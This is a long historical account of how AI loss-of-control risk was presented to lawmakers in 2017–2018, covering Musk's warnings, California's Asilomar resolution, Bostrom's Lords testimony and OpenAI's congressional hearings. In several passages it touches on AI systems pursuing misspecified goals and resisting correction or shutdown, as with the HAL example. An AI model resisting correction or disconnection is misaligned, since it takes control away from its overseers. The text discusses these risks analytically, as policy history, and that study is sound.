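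Musk was not consistent in August. On 4 August Korosec (2017), in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*, credited him with "a dose of pragmatism". Later that month he tweeted that AI carried "vastly more risk" than North Korea, with a picture bearing the words "In the end the machines will win". Stanford CIS reported Calo's reply that nothing in current research suggested AI could fully model the intelligence of even a lower mammal. That was a fair description of AI in 2017, but it is less relevant to the later systems that Musk's case for acting early was about.

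On 20 August, Musk joined 115 other robotics and AI specialists in a letter to the United Nations about autonomous weapons. The letter called for strict oversight, while the accompanying press release called for a ban on using the weapons (Morris, 2017, *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons*). Musk could join a campaign on weapons that already had a forum and a specific request, but there was no such campaign on loss of control.

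### The Asilomar Principles in California

In 2018 a state legislature did endorse a statement that mentions superintelligence, though it came from FLI. In January 2017, six months before Musk spoke in Providence, FLI had brought AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers together at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed on 23 principles. The first five deal with research, and one of them asks developers to cooperate so that they do not cut corners on safety. Thirteen more, on ethics and values, cover such subjects as privacy, shared prosperity, an arms race in autonomous weapons, and the alignment of AI systems with human values. The last five concern the longer term:

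- *Capability caution* (19): because experts disagree, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI.
- *Importance* (20): advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth, so people should plan for it with matching care and resources.
- *Risks* (21): the effort to reduce a risk should match its expected impact, especially where the risk is catastrophic or existential.
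- *Recursive self-improvement* (22): systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves need strict safety and control measures.
- *Common good* (23): developers should build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity, and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals.

FHI had given the Commons a similar warning about upper limits in 2016, and Bostrom had asked diplomats in New York for a common good principle in 2015. The principles give conclusions without the reasoning, so a legislator who read all 23 would learn that self-improving systems need strict control, but not why such a system might resist it.

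California's lawmakers were already discussing AI, but mostly not the dangers Musk had warned about. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy & Consumer Protection wrote a background paper, *Identifying the Promises and Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), for a hearing in March 2018. It focuses on jobs, bias and privacy, and mentions a "robot apocalypse" only as something from films. A month later Kevin Kiley, a Republican member of the Assembly, introduced a resolution supporting the Asilomar Principles. He thought that AI would fundamentally disrupt almost every area of policy and that the legislature had so far considered it too narrowly.

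The resolution had 73 sponsors, 52 of them Democrats, and passed the Senate on 30 August by 39 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *CA ACR215* (2018). CalMatters' *ACR 215* (2018) lists four sessions, totalling 62 minutes, at which members discussed it. The text, in the California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), expresses support for the principles as "guiding values" for AI and related policy. It creates no agency, spends no money and places no duty on any company. The governor took no part, since the resolution went from the two houses to the Secretary of State without needing his signature.

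The Future of Life Institute (FLI) called the vote "historic" in *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) but acknowledged that the principles were not enforceable. Kiley said in the article that the resolution would help reinforce California's "competitive edge" in AI. Jessica Cussins, FLI's policy lead, said that new norms were needed to counteract "dangerous race dynamics". These two aims can conflict, and the resolution did not require anyone to choose between them.

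Little suggests that Musk's speech influenced the resolution, which does not name him. In an interview with Nick-Kearney, in *Kiley*, the assemblyman said his reason was that the principles call for a dialogue between researchers and policymakers. He named FLI and MIRI as supporters, and mentioned Musk and Stephen Hawking only as people who had endorsed the principles. Musk contributed indirectly, by signing the principles, which added to their prestige, and by donating to FLI.

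The legislators may not have noticed how much they were endorsing. When another member proposed a nearly identical resolution in 2023, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) that it "does not speak specifically to the existential threat" in a recent open letter on extinction. But principle 21, which they reproduced in full, mentions existential risks. Plural's *ACR 96* (2023) records that the Assembly passed the 2023 resolution by 74 votes to none. It then went to a Senate committee.

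Some Californian lawmakers did want the state to learn more about AI, as Musk had advised. In 2019 Ed Chau, who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee, proposed a commission that would collect public views and plan trial projects in state services, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial Intelligence in State Government Services Commission* (2019). The commission would have helped the state use AI, whereas Musk wanted an agency to watch the companies building it.

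### "Nobody listened"

On 7 September 2018, the day California filed Kiley's resolution, Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he had given up trying to persuade officials to slow AI down and regulate it. "This was futile. I tried for years. Nobody listened," he said, as quoted in TimesLIVE's *Don't blame the dagga* (2018). According to Indie Auto's *Elon Musk's infamous interview* (2018), the officials he meant included President Obama, members of Congress and governors. He again suggested that the government first set up a body, this time a committee, to study the subject.

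In Sportskeeda's *Joe Rogan shares "2050 documentary" clip of Elon Musk warning governors*, Musk recalls addressing "all 50 governors", but the association counted just over 30 at the meeting. He also says that Obama "certainly listened". In April 2023 Musk wrote that he had used his only one-on-one meeting with then-President Obama to encourage AI regulation, and Fortune (2023) noted that the two had dined in San Francisco in February 2015. Obama's comments to *Wired* in 2016 suggest that he took the danger seriously, though he ranked more immediate dangers above it.

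## The House of Lords committee on AI, 2017–2018

Three months after Elon Musk spoke to the governors, Nick Bostrom testified before twelve members of the House of Lords committee on AI. No parliamentary committee had given him a better opportunity to raise the risk of people losing control of the technology, but he did not mention it.

The House of Lords set up its Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 29 June 2017 to consider the "economic, ethical and social implications" of advances in AI. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, chaired it. According to its report, *AI in the UK* (2018), the committee started from five questions, on everyday life, opportunities for Britain, risks, public engagement and ethics. Members heard 57 witnesses between October and December, visited DeepMind, and met academics from the Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge. None of the questions was specifically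 about long-term danger, but witnesses could raise it under risks or ethics.

Two members already knew Bostrom's views. Lord Giddens had asked him about *Superintelligence* at the Digital Skills Committee in 2014. Viscount Ridley, a science writer, declared that he had travelled to Mexico the year before to debate with Bostrom.

### The coming decade

Bostrom gave evidence in the first session, on 10 October, alongside Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, and Michael Wooldridge, the head of Oxford's computer science department. Hall was co-chairing a government review of the AI industry that came out five days later, so she could not discuss its contents. Clement-Jones opened with the biggest opportunities and risks of AI "over the coming decade" (House of Lords, 2017).

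Bostrom confined his answer to the ten-year period. He mentioned research that might shed light on the human brain, better search engines and advertising, and perhaps the first social effects of driverless cars. He also named surveillance, including facial recognition in China, and autonomous weapons. These examples were mild by the standards of his book, but Hall remarked that most of them were "pretty negative" and offered health care as a positive one.

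The wording made it easy for Bostrom to leave out superintelligence, but he could still have included it. The surveys in his book put the chance of human-level AI within that time at one in ten or more. If such a machine might cause human extinction, a chance that large belongs on a list of risks. Bostrom may have thought the true chance was lower, but he gave no estimate of his own, and no peer asked for one.

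When Lord Levene asked about jobs, Bostrom again limited his answer to the next ten years. He said that moving work abroad and the growth of online shopping might displace more people than AI over that period, so the government should have a general policy for the labour market. Wooldridge had doubts about general AI but was bolder about the near future. He said the technology of driverless cars was "solved" and that seeing them on motorways within five years was entirely plausible.

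Bostrom gave his longest answer of the session when Baroness Grender asked whether Britain might one day regret selling the NHS's medical data cheaply. He thought the data's value for training an algorithm might not last, because other countries were releasing their own, and China had just put between one and two million health records online. A company that wanted to go on advising British patients would still need access to their records, so the NHS would have something to bargain with.

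Ridley asked whether the government was doing enough. Bostrom described how Canada had responded when American companies hired away its academics, with 125 million Canadian dollars for a national strategy and a further 170 million from governments and industry for a new institute. He thought that, DeepMind aside, Britain risked losing its lead unless it too treated AI as a national priority. This was reasonable advice on industrial policy, but it was in tension with what he had told Giddens's earlier committee, that faster progress might be bad for humanity because it left less time to prepare. A country that spends more to keep its lead also adds to the race that his own institute feared. He did not mention this tension.

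### Wooldridge, Giddens and the Chinese room

Wooldridge had said in his written evidence that there had been essentially no progress in general AI, and Ridley asked how this fitted with programs that can now learn without an expert's help. Wooldridge replied that general AI was "the big dream", the kind of conscious machine seen in Hollywood films that could hold a conversation like theirs. He said the real progress of the past decade had been in narrow tasks such as recognising faces, where a program can train on many examples of right and wrong answers. He did not think general AI was impossible, but said it was "not in sight at the moment".

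Wooldridge was right about what had been achieved by 2017, but his definition tied general AI to consciousness. Bostrom, sitting next to him, did not object. Stuart Russell had rejected that link in the passage MIRI sent to the White House, because a machine can pursue the wrong goal without being conscious. A peer who accepted Wooldridge's definition could reasonably conclude that there was nothing to worry about until machines became conscious.

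Giddens then asked whether general AI was merely a long way off or faced a logical obstacle. He cited the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and the person uses the rules to look up which characters to pass back. The answers look fluent, but the person doesn't understand them. Searle argued that a computer likewise handles symbols by their form without understanding what they mean. Giddens added that mastering meaning requires being an agent in the real world with a deep knowledge of human society, and he could not see how AI would ever achieve that.

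Clement-Jones told Bostrom to treat the session as a seminar. Bostrom said that in older AI programs, the letter A might stand for "apple". The program could draw logical conclusions from the symbol but could not recognise an apple. A newer system learns what apples look like from many pictures. An artificial agent can also handle virtual apples, and a robot could handle real ones, so its symbol for an apple is linked to sight and movement, unlike the symbol in the older programs.

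This reply answers Giddens's version of the objection better than Searle's, because Giddens wanted a machine to have contact with the world and Bostrom showed how it might. Searle had considered a robot with cameras as early as 1980 and answered that the cameras only supply it with more symbols. The dispute hardly matters for safety. Bostrom's book defines intelligence as skill at prediction and planning, and a system with enough of that skill could outmanoeuvre people even if Searle is right that it understands nothing. Had Bostrom said so, the committee could easily have gone on to ask what such a system might be planning for. Giddens instead said the question mattered for how far AI would intrude into job markets.

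Bostrom gave the peers one useful warning. He said that when people see a robot do something, they assume it can also do whatever else a person with that skill could do, but abilities that go together in humans may not go together in machines. Beating the world's best Go player is therefore poor evidence of general intelligence. His point also implies, though he did not say so, that a machine's failure at something easy is poor evidence that it is harmless.

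In *Mike Wooldridge speaks on AI at The House of Lords*, Wooldridge recalls that he wanted to sound enthusiastic but measured, and "to dispel some of the crazier ideas circulating". He goes further in writing than he did in person, saying that he sees no path from current methods to conscious machines. He also thinks that dire predictions in the press did as much as technical progress to create the interest in AI. If so, warnings about superintelligence helped bring about the inquiry, although its first session largely passed over them.

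### Regulation and the common good

The Bishop of Oxford asked whether AI needed regulation, "either now or within the next decade". Wooldridge opposed a general AI law and preferred to look at particular areas, such as health care and data protection. Clement-Jones asked Bostrom whether he agreed, and Bostrom said yes but that he would add something.

He then made the remarks that came closest to discussing superintelligence that day. He said many machine-learning researchers wanted their work to serve the social good, especially when they considered the "more radical visions" of what would happen if the field really succeeded. He thought it might not be too early to commit to making the move to an era of machine intelligence benefit all of humanity, not just one company or nation, but stressed that he was not proposing a law for the following year.

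Bostrom had put much the same idea to diplomats in New York in 2015, as a "common good principle" for superintelligence. In the Lords he kept the principle but left out superintelligence, so the peers heard a pleasant aspiration about sharing benefits. The principle also does not address control. A company could sincerely intend its system to benefit everyone and still build one that nobody could correct. *Academics advise UK Parliament against implementing general AI law*, a trade press report from FinanceFeeds, took its headline from the part of the exchange on which the witnesses agreed.

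A few minutes later, Ridley returned to the common good and read out a sentence from FHI's written evidence, which suggested that the government begin with a commitment to develop AI for the common good and so signal British leadership. He compared this with the Warnock report on embryo research and asked whether a country could "steal a march" by settling the ethics first. "Not exactly," Bostrom said, because he did not think anyone could work out all the ethics of AI in advance. Bostrom, FHI's director, was cooler about the comparison than FHI had been the year before, when it joined other organisations in asking the Commons for a "Warnock-style" commission. He did think Britain could "occupy the moral high ground", and that this would attract talented researchers who wanted responsible employers. He volunteered that he might have a conflict of interest, since academics like him did this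 kind of work.

The argument suited peers who wanted Britain to compete, because it presented ethics as a way to recruit staff. It would be less persuasive to a government that found it could recruit them without a commitment to ethics.

Wooldridge had come to calm people down, but he gave the session its most frightening example. He asked the peers to imagine "flying landmines", cheap drones carrying a camera, a small computer and explosives, which would fly around London and blow up beside any human being they recognised. He said a smart master's student could already build one, and he wanted a debate about whether British companies should be allowed to make and sell them. Five weeks later, Russell showed delegates in Geneva a film on the same theme. Wooldridge writes that some press reports portrayed him as an uncritical flag-waver for AI, and on this evidence his complaint is fair.

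With two minutes left, Clement-Jones asked each witness to name the most important thing to do. Bostrom suggested that Britain study Canada's strategy, make government data easier to use responsibly, and employ officials who understood the technology. He again asked for a long-term vision of AI as a public good. He did not ask for research on the control problem, which had been his main request in New York.

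### The written evidence

The organisations were more forthcoming in their written evidence. Beard (2017), in *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, summarises CSER's submission in three parts. In the first, CSER argues that the committee should care about who gains from AI as well as how much is gained. In the second, it answers the committee's question on ethical implications and discusses the potential for future advances to pose catastrophic risk. In the third, it considers what governments might do and accepts that their intervention could make the problem worse as well as better.

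That last admission is unusual in a submission from people who want governments to act, and it is well founded. A government that takes the power of advanced AI seriously may try to slow its development or to build it before anyone else does.

The Entrepreneurs Network noted that FHI's evidence was also explicit about long-term safety. But Ridley chose to read out the passage about British leadership, which suggests how a busy member might use such a document. CSER and FHI both linked the long-term future to a fair distribution of AI's benefits, which peers already agreed was important.

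The Leverhulme Centre also sent evidence, mainly by its director, Stephen Cave. According to Beard, staff and collaborators from both Cambridge centres contributed to it, and a Leverhulme researcher had contributed to CSER's. The committee therefore had two documents from one circle of people, as the Commons had in 2016. (Beard and Cave later gave evidence in person to another Lords inquiry, on risk planning.)

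Other submissions took the opposite view. In *Response to the Call for Evidence by the House of Lords*, Wallace (2017) wrote on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, that there was little or no evidence for "hyperbolic fears" about AI, among which he listed mass unemployment, loss of privacy, bias, and human extinction or enslavement. The list groups together very different concerns. Researchers had already documented bias in working systems, whereas the argument that AI could cause human extinction concerned machines that did not exist, so evidence that would settle the question of bias has little bearing on extinction.

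### The report of April 2018

The committee published its report on 16 April 2018. Its members dealt with superintelligence in one sentence of the summary, writing that they had discussed machines that "far surpass our own cognitive abilities" but believed the real opportunities and risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". Many of the hopes and fears about AI seemed to them "out of kilter with reality".

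The House of Lords committee said in the first chapter of its report that it would use "AI" to mean narrow systems unless it stated otherwise, because there had been "little to no progress" towards artificial general intelligence. Its only cited source for this was Wooldridge's written evidence. The committee defined general intelligence as broad ability across all of a person's intellectual capacities, and included machines that could "simulate convincingly" those capacities. In the hearing, however, Wooldridge had been talking about conscious machines. Even if he was right that nobody was any closer to consciousness, that did not settle how close anybody was to a convincing simulation.

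The committee returned to the subject in its chapter on public attitudes. It reported that many AI researchers blamed Hollywood and the press for frightening people, and that such stories drew attention away from immediate threats and towards ones that were "still remote", such as superintelligent AI. It cited submissions from John Naughton, a professor who wrote about technology for a newspaper, and Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist who campaigned against autonomous weapons. Both were informed witnesses, but neither their submissions nor Wooldridge's amounted to a survey of the field. The committee did not contrast them with the submissions from Oxford and Cambridge in either passage.

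The committee had three months of hearings and a remit covering the economy, schools and the health service, so it had good reason to concentrate on AI that already existed. It nevertheless passed judgement on the long term on thin evidence, when it could have said that it was leaving the subject to others.

The committee's report does use the safety organisations' work, but in a different way. Its introduction follows an ordinary person through a day full of AI, including a forged email that imitates their partner's writing style. A footnote credits *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2018 report by 26 experts, which FHI, CSER and OpenAI had published with two other organisations. Because the subject was crime, the members could address it without a theory of superintelligence. The committee recommended that research funders ask applicants to show how others might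 misuse their work. It also gave autonomous weapons a separate section, with a comparison of different countries' definitions.

To explain their caution, the members recounted how enthusiasm for AI had collapsed twice, in the 1970s and at the end of the 1980s, after researchers promised too much. The Entrepreneurs Network answered that Lord Kelvin had declared heavier-than-air flight impossible eight years before the Wright brothers flew, and that Lord Rutherford had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933. It also calculated from survey figures that 14 per cent of experts thought AI might soon be both superintelligent and hostile.

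It is easy to find examples on either side. One of the committee's own was Sir James Lighthill, who correctly doubted, in a 1973 report to the Science Research Council, that general-purpose AI would arrive in the twentieth century. The 14 per cent figure is better evidence than such examples. It is a rough figure, produced by combining answers to separate questions, but even a much smaller one would have justified more than one sentence of discussion.

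The committee proposed five principles as the basis of a voluntary code. The first was that AI should serve the common good and benefit humanity. This was very close to what Bostrom and FHI had requested, though the idea was common enough to have come from elsewhere. The members thought AI-specific regulation inappropriate "at this stage" and wanted existing regulators to handle AI in their own sectors, as Wooldridge had advised. They also asked the government to convene a global summit on norms for developing and using AI. Ridley's hope of gaining an early lead was more evident in the outcome than any of the warnings. Clement-Jones spoke of a "unique opportunity" to lead the world in ethical AI, according to UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018).

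The government sent the customary reply, which is listed among official documents on AI in AI Standards Hub's *Official policy proposals and consultations*. The committee's summary contains no recommendation on superintelligence, so ministers had none to accept or reject. Peers returned to the subject in a debate in January 2026. According to Parallel Parliament, a speaker cited warnings from the head of an AI company and from the government's AI Security Institute.

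### The July 2018 meeting on long-term risk

Bostrom finally made his case to British politicians three months after the report came out, at a meeting that two all-party groups held in the House of Commons. The website of the APPG for Future Generations dates the meeting to 19 July 2017, but the year must be 2018. According to CSER (2018), Cambridge students created the group in October 2017 and launched it in January 2018, and the meeting took place on a Thursday, which 19 July was in 2018 but not in 2017. One of the speakers also referred to the *Malicious Use* report, which had not come out by July 2017.

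The other host was the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, which Clement-Jones co-chaired when his inquiry began. Martin Rees chaired the event and asked the audience to consider how people in the twenty-second century would regard AI.

Edward Felten, who had helped run the White House consultation of 2016, spoke first and argued against an intelligence explosion. He expected AI to keep advancing one narrow field at a time, with people coordinating the separate systems and developing new ones, so that society would face a series of small shocks. He said people might lose control by building systems too complex and interconnected for anyone to understand or secure, but machines would not seize it. He also thought people would use machines to attack and oppress one another. He advised experimenting with policy while the problems were still growing slowly, an approach that depends on the slow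 growth Bostrom doubted.

Joanna Bryson gave a more technical reason for scepticism. She argued that intelligence is computation, a physical process that uses time, space and energy. An agent with *b* options at each step that plans *d* steps ahead has to search among *b* to the power of *d* possible plans to find the right one. With 100 possible actions, there are 10,000 two-step plans and a million three-step plans. There are more possible 35-move games of chess than atoms in the universe. Running many computers at once saves time but not energy. She concluded that omniscience is not a real threat and that no single algorithm will solve all of AI.

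Bryson's arithmetic rules out a machine that examines every possibility. It is a weaker argument against a machine that has learned which possibilities to ignore, as people do and as AlphaGo did. Such a machine would need only to plan better than its opponents. Bryson herself worried about inequality and the insecurity of unstable work. She wanted the law to hold people and companies responsible for their AI products, because punishment and reward influence people but not machines.

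Bostrom told the meeting that there was a very real chance of superior general AI in the next few decades. He pointed to deep learning, which lets one kind of algorithm learn many tasks from raw data without people first breaking each problem into parts. He set out three challenges. The first was to keep control of increasingly powerful systems. If people failed, he said, it was "virtually certain" that the systems would harm humanity sooner or later. The second was to prevent a race between countries, which he said "should really scare us". The third was to avoid mistreating AI systems, if digital minds turned out to deserve moral consideration as laboratory mice do.

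Neither organisation's account includes an explanation from him of why an uncontrolled system would be so certain to do harm, and his 2014 evidence to the Lords did not include one either. Both accounts are summaries and may have left it out. He still said more about losing control that evening than he had said to the select committee, whose question about the coming decade had not invited the subject. The all-party groups, however, did not have to produce a report as the committee did.

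Bryson spoke before Bostrom and could not reply to him, so she published two corrections with her remarks. The first concerned AlphaGo, which she reports Bostrom cited as a case of explosive growth that showed how AI could overcome the numbers she had described. She answered that graphs by Felten and by the researcher Miles Brundage showed that progress at Go had been linear and that the date of AlphaGo's victory had been predictable to within a few months. She argued that people were surprised only because they had ignored steady progress until a machine passed the human level. She added that Go is a game, designed to be fun for people, and that the same methods might fail on problems nobody had designed.

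If she is right about the graphs, AlphaGo is poor evidence for an intelligence explosion. But her explanation of the surprise is less reassuring, because it means steady progress can catch nearly everyone unprepared. This strengthens the case Greg Brockman had made to the Senate for measuring AI progress.

Her second correction was about safety research. Bostrom had apparently said that people had taken AI safety seriously for about five years and that a few groups now worked on it. Bryson called this "false" and said it drove her "insane". She argued that AI safety was part of software safety, which engineers had studied for decades, and she had written her own doctoral thesis on systems engineering for human-like AI in the 1990s. The disagreement is partly about what "AI safety" means. Engineers had long known how to make software fail safely, but few had studied systems that resist correction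 because it would interfere with their goals. Her complaint is still reasonable, since a politician who heard Bostrom could have overlooked a whole profession with relevant advice.

Shahar Avin of CSER, the last speaker, had the most practical suggestions, and politicians did not have to decide whether Bostrom or Felten was right to use them. He described four things that a government might try to regulate. Algorithms were a poor choice because ideas spread freely. Data was already regulated, and talent could move abroad. Hardware was easier to control because it is physical and some countries have far more of it than others. But governments knew very little about what people were using it for, and Avin thought they could not regulate it well until they knew more.

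### Rees in the Lords, November 2018

The Lords debated the committee's report on 19 November 2018. The Entrepreneurs Network had suggested that the committee talk to Rees, a founder of CSER and a member of the Lords, if it wanted a more open mind about the long term. In *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate*, Rees called the report "timely and balanced" and did not object to its dismissal of superintelligence.

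He spoke mostly about existing or approaching problems. He said that people should be able to contest a prison sentence or credit rating decided by an algorithm, and that companies that held everyone's data were gaining power at the expense of governments. He summarised the *Malicious Use* report for the House. He noted that researchers and companies agreed on the need for "robust and beneficial" AI, a phrase from FLI's 2015 open letter, but that tensions were appearing now that AI could make a lot of money.

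Near the end, Rees discussed more capable machines. He said a program can learn by playing millions of games, but to learn about human behaviour it would have to watch real people in real homes, who are very slow by comparison. This was a practical version of Giddens's point about meaning. Rees thought machines might never get past this barrier, but that if they did, their far faster thoughts "could then give them advantages over us". He did not say what might follow. He mentioned, without taking a side, that AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, had reached its goal years before its makers expected, and that the roboticist Rodney Brooks thought such projections would remain science fiction for a long time.

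He asked the minister only whether robots' earnings could pay for Scandinavian levels of welfare, with enough carers for everyone who needed them.

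## OpenAI before the US House of Representatives, 2018–2019

Jack Clark, strategy and communications director of OpenAI, a laboratory that was trying to build AGI, testified to the US House of Representatives on 18 April 2018, two days after the Lords committee published its report. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, followed on 26 June. Brockman had said little about AGI in his written statement to the Senate in 2016, but he told the House that it might arrive sooner than most people expected and that nobody knew how hard it would be to make it safe. Clark testified twice more in June 2019.

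### Clark's three requests

Clark spoke at the last of three hearings on AI held by the Oversight Committee's subcommittee on information technology. Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, chaired the subcommittee, and Robin Kelly of Illinois was its senior Democrat. The transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *Game Changers* (2018), shows that Clark testified under oath alongside three other witnesses: Gary Shapiro, who led a trade association of consumer technology companies; Terah Lyons, who had worked on the White House consultation of 2016 and now ran the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and non-profits; and Ben Buchanan, who studied cybersecurity at Harvard.

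In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2018) asked the government to help develop ethical norms for AI, train more researchers, and measure the field's progress. On training, he noted that Berkeley admitted 13 of 474 applicants for doctoral places in AI in 2011, and 46 of 2,229 in 2018.

Clark's testimony was most detailed on measurement. He helped produce the AI Index, a Stanford project that tracks progress in the field, and he listed what its staff could not find out. Makers of self-driving cars kept their performance figures secret, researchers had no standard settings for testing robots, and there was little information on where governments and companies were using AI or whether it was ready for use in health care. Clark suggested that one agency, perhaps the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), should lead the government's measurement of AI. He also raised the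 idea of reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote more than 700 reports for Congress between 1972 and 1995. He wrote that members would get the most reliable view of a subject by learning about it themselves, however well-meaning the witnesses were.

Clark did not discuss AGI in the body of his statement, or say there that OpenAI was trying to build it. He attached OpenAI's new charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In the charter, OpenAI worries that the last stage of development could become a race without time for safety precautions. It promises to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, typically one with a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and to help that project instead.

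### The *Malicious Use* report

Clark based his case for norms on *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the report that OpenAI had co-written and the Lords committee had cited. As he summarised it, the report starts from the fact that the same AI technique can be used for good or harm. A method that finds tumours in x-rays can also help someone watch or target individuals. Criminals could add AI to existing hacking methods, forge more convincing messages, or turn cleaning robots into bomb carriers. Kelly read out the report's forecast that cyberattacks would become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace.

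Clark thought arms control and similar tools would not work on software, because it spreads easily, runs on ordinary computers and has developers all over the world. He wanted developers to look at their own work as an attacker would, and to think carefully before releasing anything others could easily misuse.

His evidence that norms work was that when researchers exposed biased systems, the companies running them usually made changes without any new law. This precedent is weaker than he suggested, because criminals don't have reputations to protect as those companies did. Norms could still help by persuading developers not to publish the most dangerous tools, provided nearly all of them agree.

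Darrell Issa, a California Republican, asked whether the Commerce Department needed powers over AI exports like those the United States used to restrict exports of satellite and nuclear technology. Clark called this "a question of existential importance to, basically, the world", but said export controls did not really apply, because AI runs on consumer hardware and uses mathematics that people can learn in high school. Two months later Brockman told another House panel that OpenAI's latest system had needed a cluster of around 10,000 machines. Clark was right that ideas and small programs are hard to contain, but the largest training runs depended on equipment that a government could count, as Shahar Avin of CSER told British politicians in July.

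### HAL and the wrong goal

Issa also played the subcommittee a recording of HAL 9000, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, shutting down. In the film, HAL kills members of the crew after learning that they plan to disconnect it, which dramatizes the fourth part of Bostrom's argument. But Issa complained that HAL "didn't have to answer honestly". He wanted algorithms that people could question and diagnose, and he moved on to privacy standards and companies' legal liability. In reply, no witness discussed why a machine might resist disconnection.

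Clark came close to explaining the problem of choosing the wrong goal for an AI system when Hurd asked how the government might judge a contest to reduce overpayments by Medicare, the health programme for older Americans. Clark said that AI researchers call a system's goal its objective function, and that you get whatever you optimise for, so choosing the wrong goal means working mindlessly towards it. He then suggested scoring the entries by how quickly a person moved through the system, and said he couldn't think of anything too bad that would happen. He did advise measuring and analysing the goal before setting it. His example shows the need for this, because a program scored only on speed could approve every claim at once and so increase overpayments.

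Hurd asked Lyons what the next technical milestone would be. She named systems that could handle more general tasks, and he asked whether that meant nine months, a decade or twenty years. She answered "probably decades" but warned that the witnesses might disagree with one another. When Hurd asked what stood in the way, she said she was too far from the technical research to answer. Hurd then asked Buchanan about bias instead of putting the question to Clark, who was also on the panel and whose employer was working on general systems.

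Buchanan made the most direct comment on loss of control. He said that AI safety brings to mind *Terminator* and machines taking over the world, and that the real risk is more subtle but "still quite severe". He did not describe that risk, and no member asked him to.

In September the subcommittee's leaders published their conclusions in *Rise of the Machines* (Hurd and Kelly, 2018). They defined general AI but explained that their examples all concerned narrow AI. They named four challenges: jobs, privacy, bias and malicious use. Only malicious use was also a subject of the safety organisations' work. They mainly recommended more federal spending on research to keep the United States ahead, and were especially worried about Russia or China overtaking it. They also thought the government had to improve its ability to understand AI, as Clark had urged.

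### Brockman on AGI

The June hearing came closer to addressing advanced AI risk. Two subcommittees of the House Science Committee held it jointly, and the committee's hearing charter said its purpose included understanding the difference between narrow and general AI. According to the committee's transcript, *Artificial Intelligence: With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2018), Barbara Comstock, the Virginia Republican who presided, opened by saying that AGI was decades away. She then quoted Elon Musk's warning to the governors and his tweet comparing AI with North Korea, and asked whether people might one day lose control of machines they had made. She said this sounded far-fetched, but scientists were discussing it. When she questioned the witnesses, she asked how AI might change education.

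Tim Persons, the chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, testified first. He said that general AI was unlikely to be fully achieved "for decades if at all". Brockman spoke next and told the members that AGI might be in reach sooner than people commonly expected.

In *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, Brockman used the charter's definition of AGI and gave examples of the work it would cover, such as starting companies, making business deals and writing books. He argued that AI was already becoming more general. Programmers used to write a separate system for each problem, but researchers now used one basic technique, the neural network, for images, speech and translation, and changed mainly the data it learned from. On a standard test, image recognition accuracy had risen from 75 per cent in 2011 to about 98 per cent in 2017, compared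 with about 95 per cent for people.

He also described a system OpenAI had announced the day before, which played Dota 2, a complex team video game, at a semi-professional level. It had learned by playing the equivalent of 180 years of games against itself every day.

### The growth of computing power

His main evidence was a study of "compute", the amount of calculation used to train a system. OpenAI had found that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012, growing 300,000-fold. At the 18-month doubling time of Moore's law, the usual yardstick for progress in computer chips, it would have grown only 12-fold.

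A quantity that doubles every 3.5 months takes about 64 months to grow 300,000 times, and in that time a quantity that follows Moore's law grows about 12 times. The two figures therefore agree, though they cover a little over five years, not the six that Brockman mentioned. He expected the trend to last at least five more years. To illustrate this, he asked the members to imagine a phone battery that had once lasted a day, now lasted 800 years, and in five years would last 100 million years.

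The comparison is vivid but unsuited to his purpose, because it measures only the compute that developers put into a system. Nobody knew how much compute AGI would require, or whether any amount would be enough without new ideas. The forecast was also demanding, since five more years of doubling every 3.5 months would multiply compute by about 145,000. If chips improved only as fast as Moore's law, the largest training run would need around 14,000 times as many chips. Brockman pointed to more than 45 start-ups designing better chips for AI, but he did not discuss who would pay for so many chips.

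He concluded that he did not know whether the "tsunami of compute", combined with better algorithms, would produce AGI, and that it was unwise to be too confident either way. He gave no probability or date, although he had offered the Senate a wide range in 2016.

Daniel Lipinski, an Illinois Democrat, asked the first two witnesses why they disagreed. Brockman said the next five years lay "in a fog" as long as hardware kept improving at its current rate. Persons replied that many specialists were mildly sceptical, because the problems were extremely complex and nobody had properly defined human intelligence. Those are good reasons to expect difficulty, but they do not support an estimate of decades, and Persons did not dispute the growth in compute. Brockman's careful argument that AGI could not be ruled out soon was stronger than Persons's general impression that it was remote, mainly because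 Brockman claimed less.

Bill Foster, another Illinois Democrat, had used neural networks as a particle physicist in the 1990s and had worked through part of a tutorial on Google's AI software during a government shutdown. He said the algorithms had not changed very much but the difference in computing power was "breathtaking". He expected a huge leap forward even if nobody had another brilliant idea.

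### What Brockman said could go wrong

Brockman told the members that the core danger of AGI was rapid change, which could leave people in a bad situation before they realised where they were heading. He gave three ways this could happen: machines could pursue goals that their operators had specified wrongly, malicious people could take over systems already in use, or an economy could grow without improving anyone's life.

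In his written statement, Brockman compared the first of these to Bear Stearns, the investment bank that collapsed in 2008, meaning that a system could do great social harm "in blind pursuit of a poorly-specified goal". Like Musk's airliner example, the comparison shows how harm can occur without malice. But regulators arranged a sale of Bear Stearns within days, so it is a poor analogy for a failure that nobody can reverse. Brockman did not mention extinction or superintelligence in the statement, or explain why a system with the wrong goal might stop people from correcting it.

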